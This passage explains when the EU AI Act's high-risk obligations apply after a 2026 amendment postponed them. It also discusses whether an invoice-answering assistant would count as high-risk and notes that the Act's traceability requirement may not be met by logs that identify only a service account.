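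These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products, the trade association Leaseurope gives the date as 2 August 2028.

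The invoice assistant probably isn't high-risk, because it answers questions about suppliers' bills. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to assess the clerks' performance. In the listed fields, the Act exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work without materially influencing a decision. It doesn't exempt systems that profile people.

The Act requires events to be traceable but doesn't prescribe a method, such as a delegation chain or a shared request identifier. A high-risk assistant that logs every event might still fail this requirement if the log identifies only a service account.
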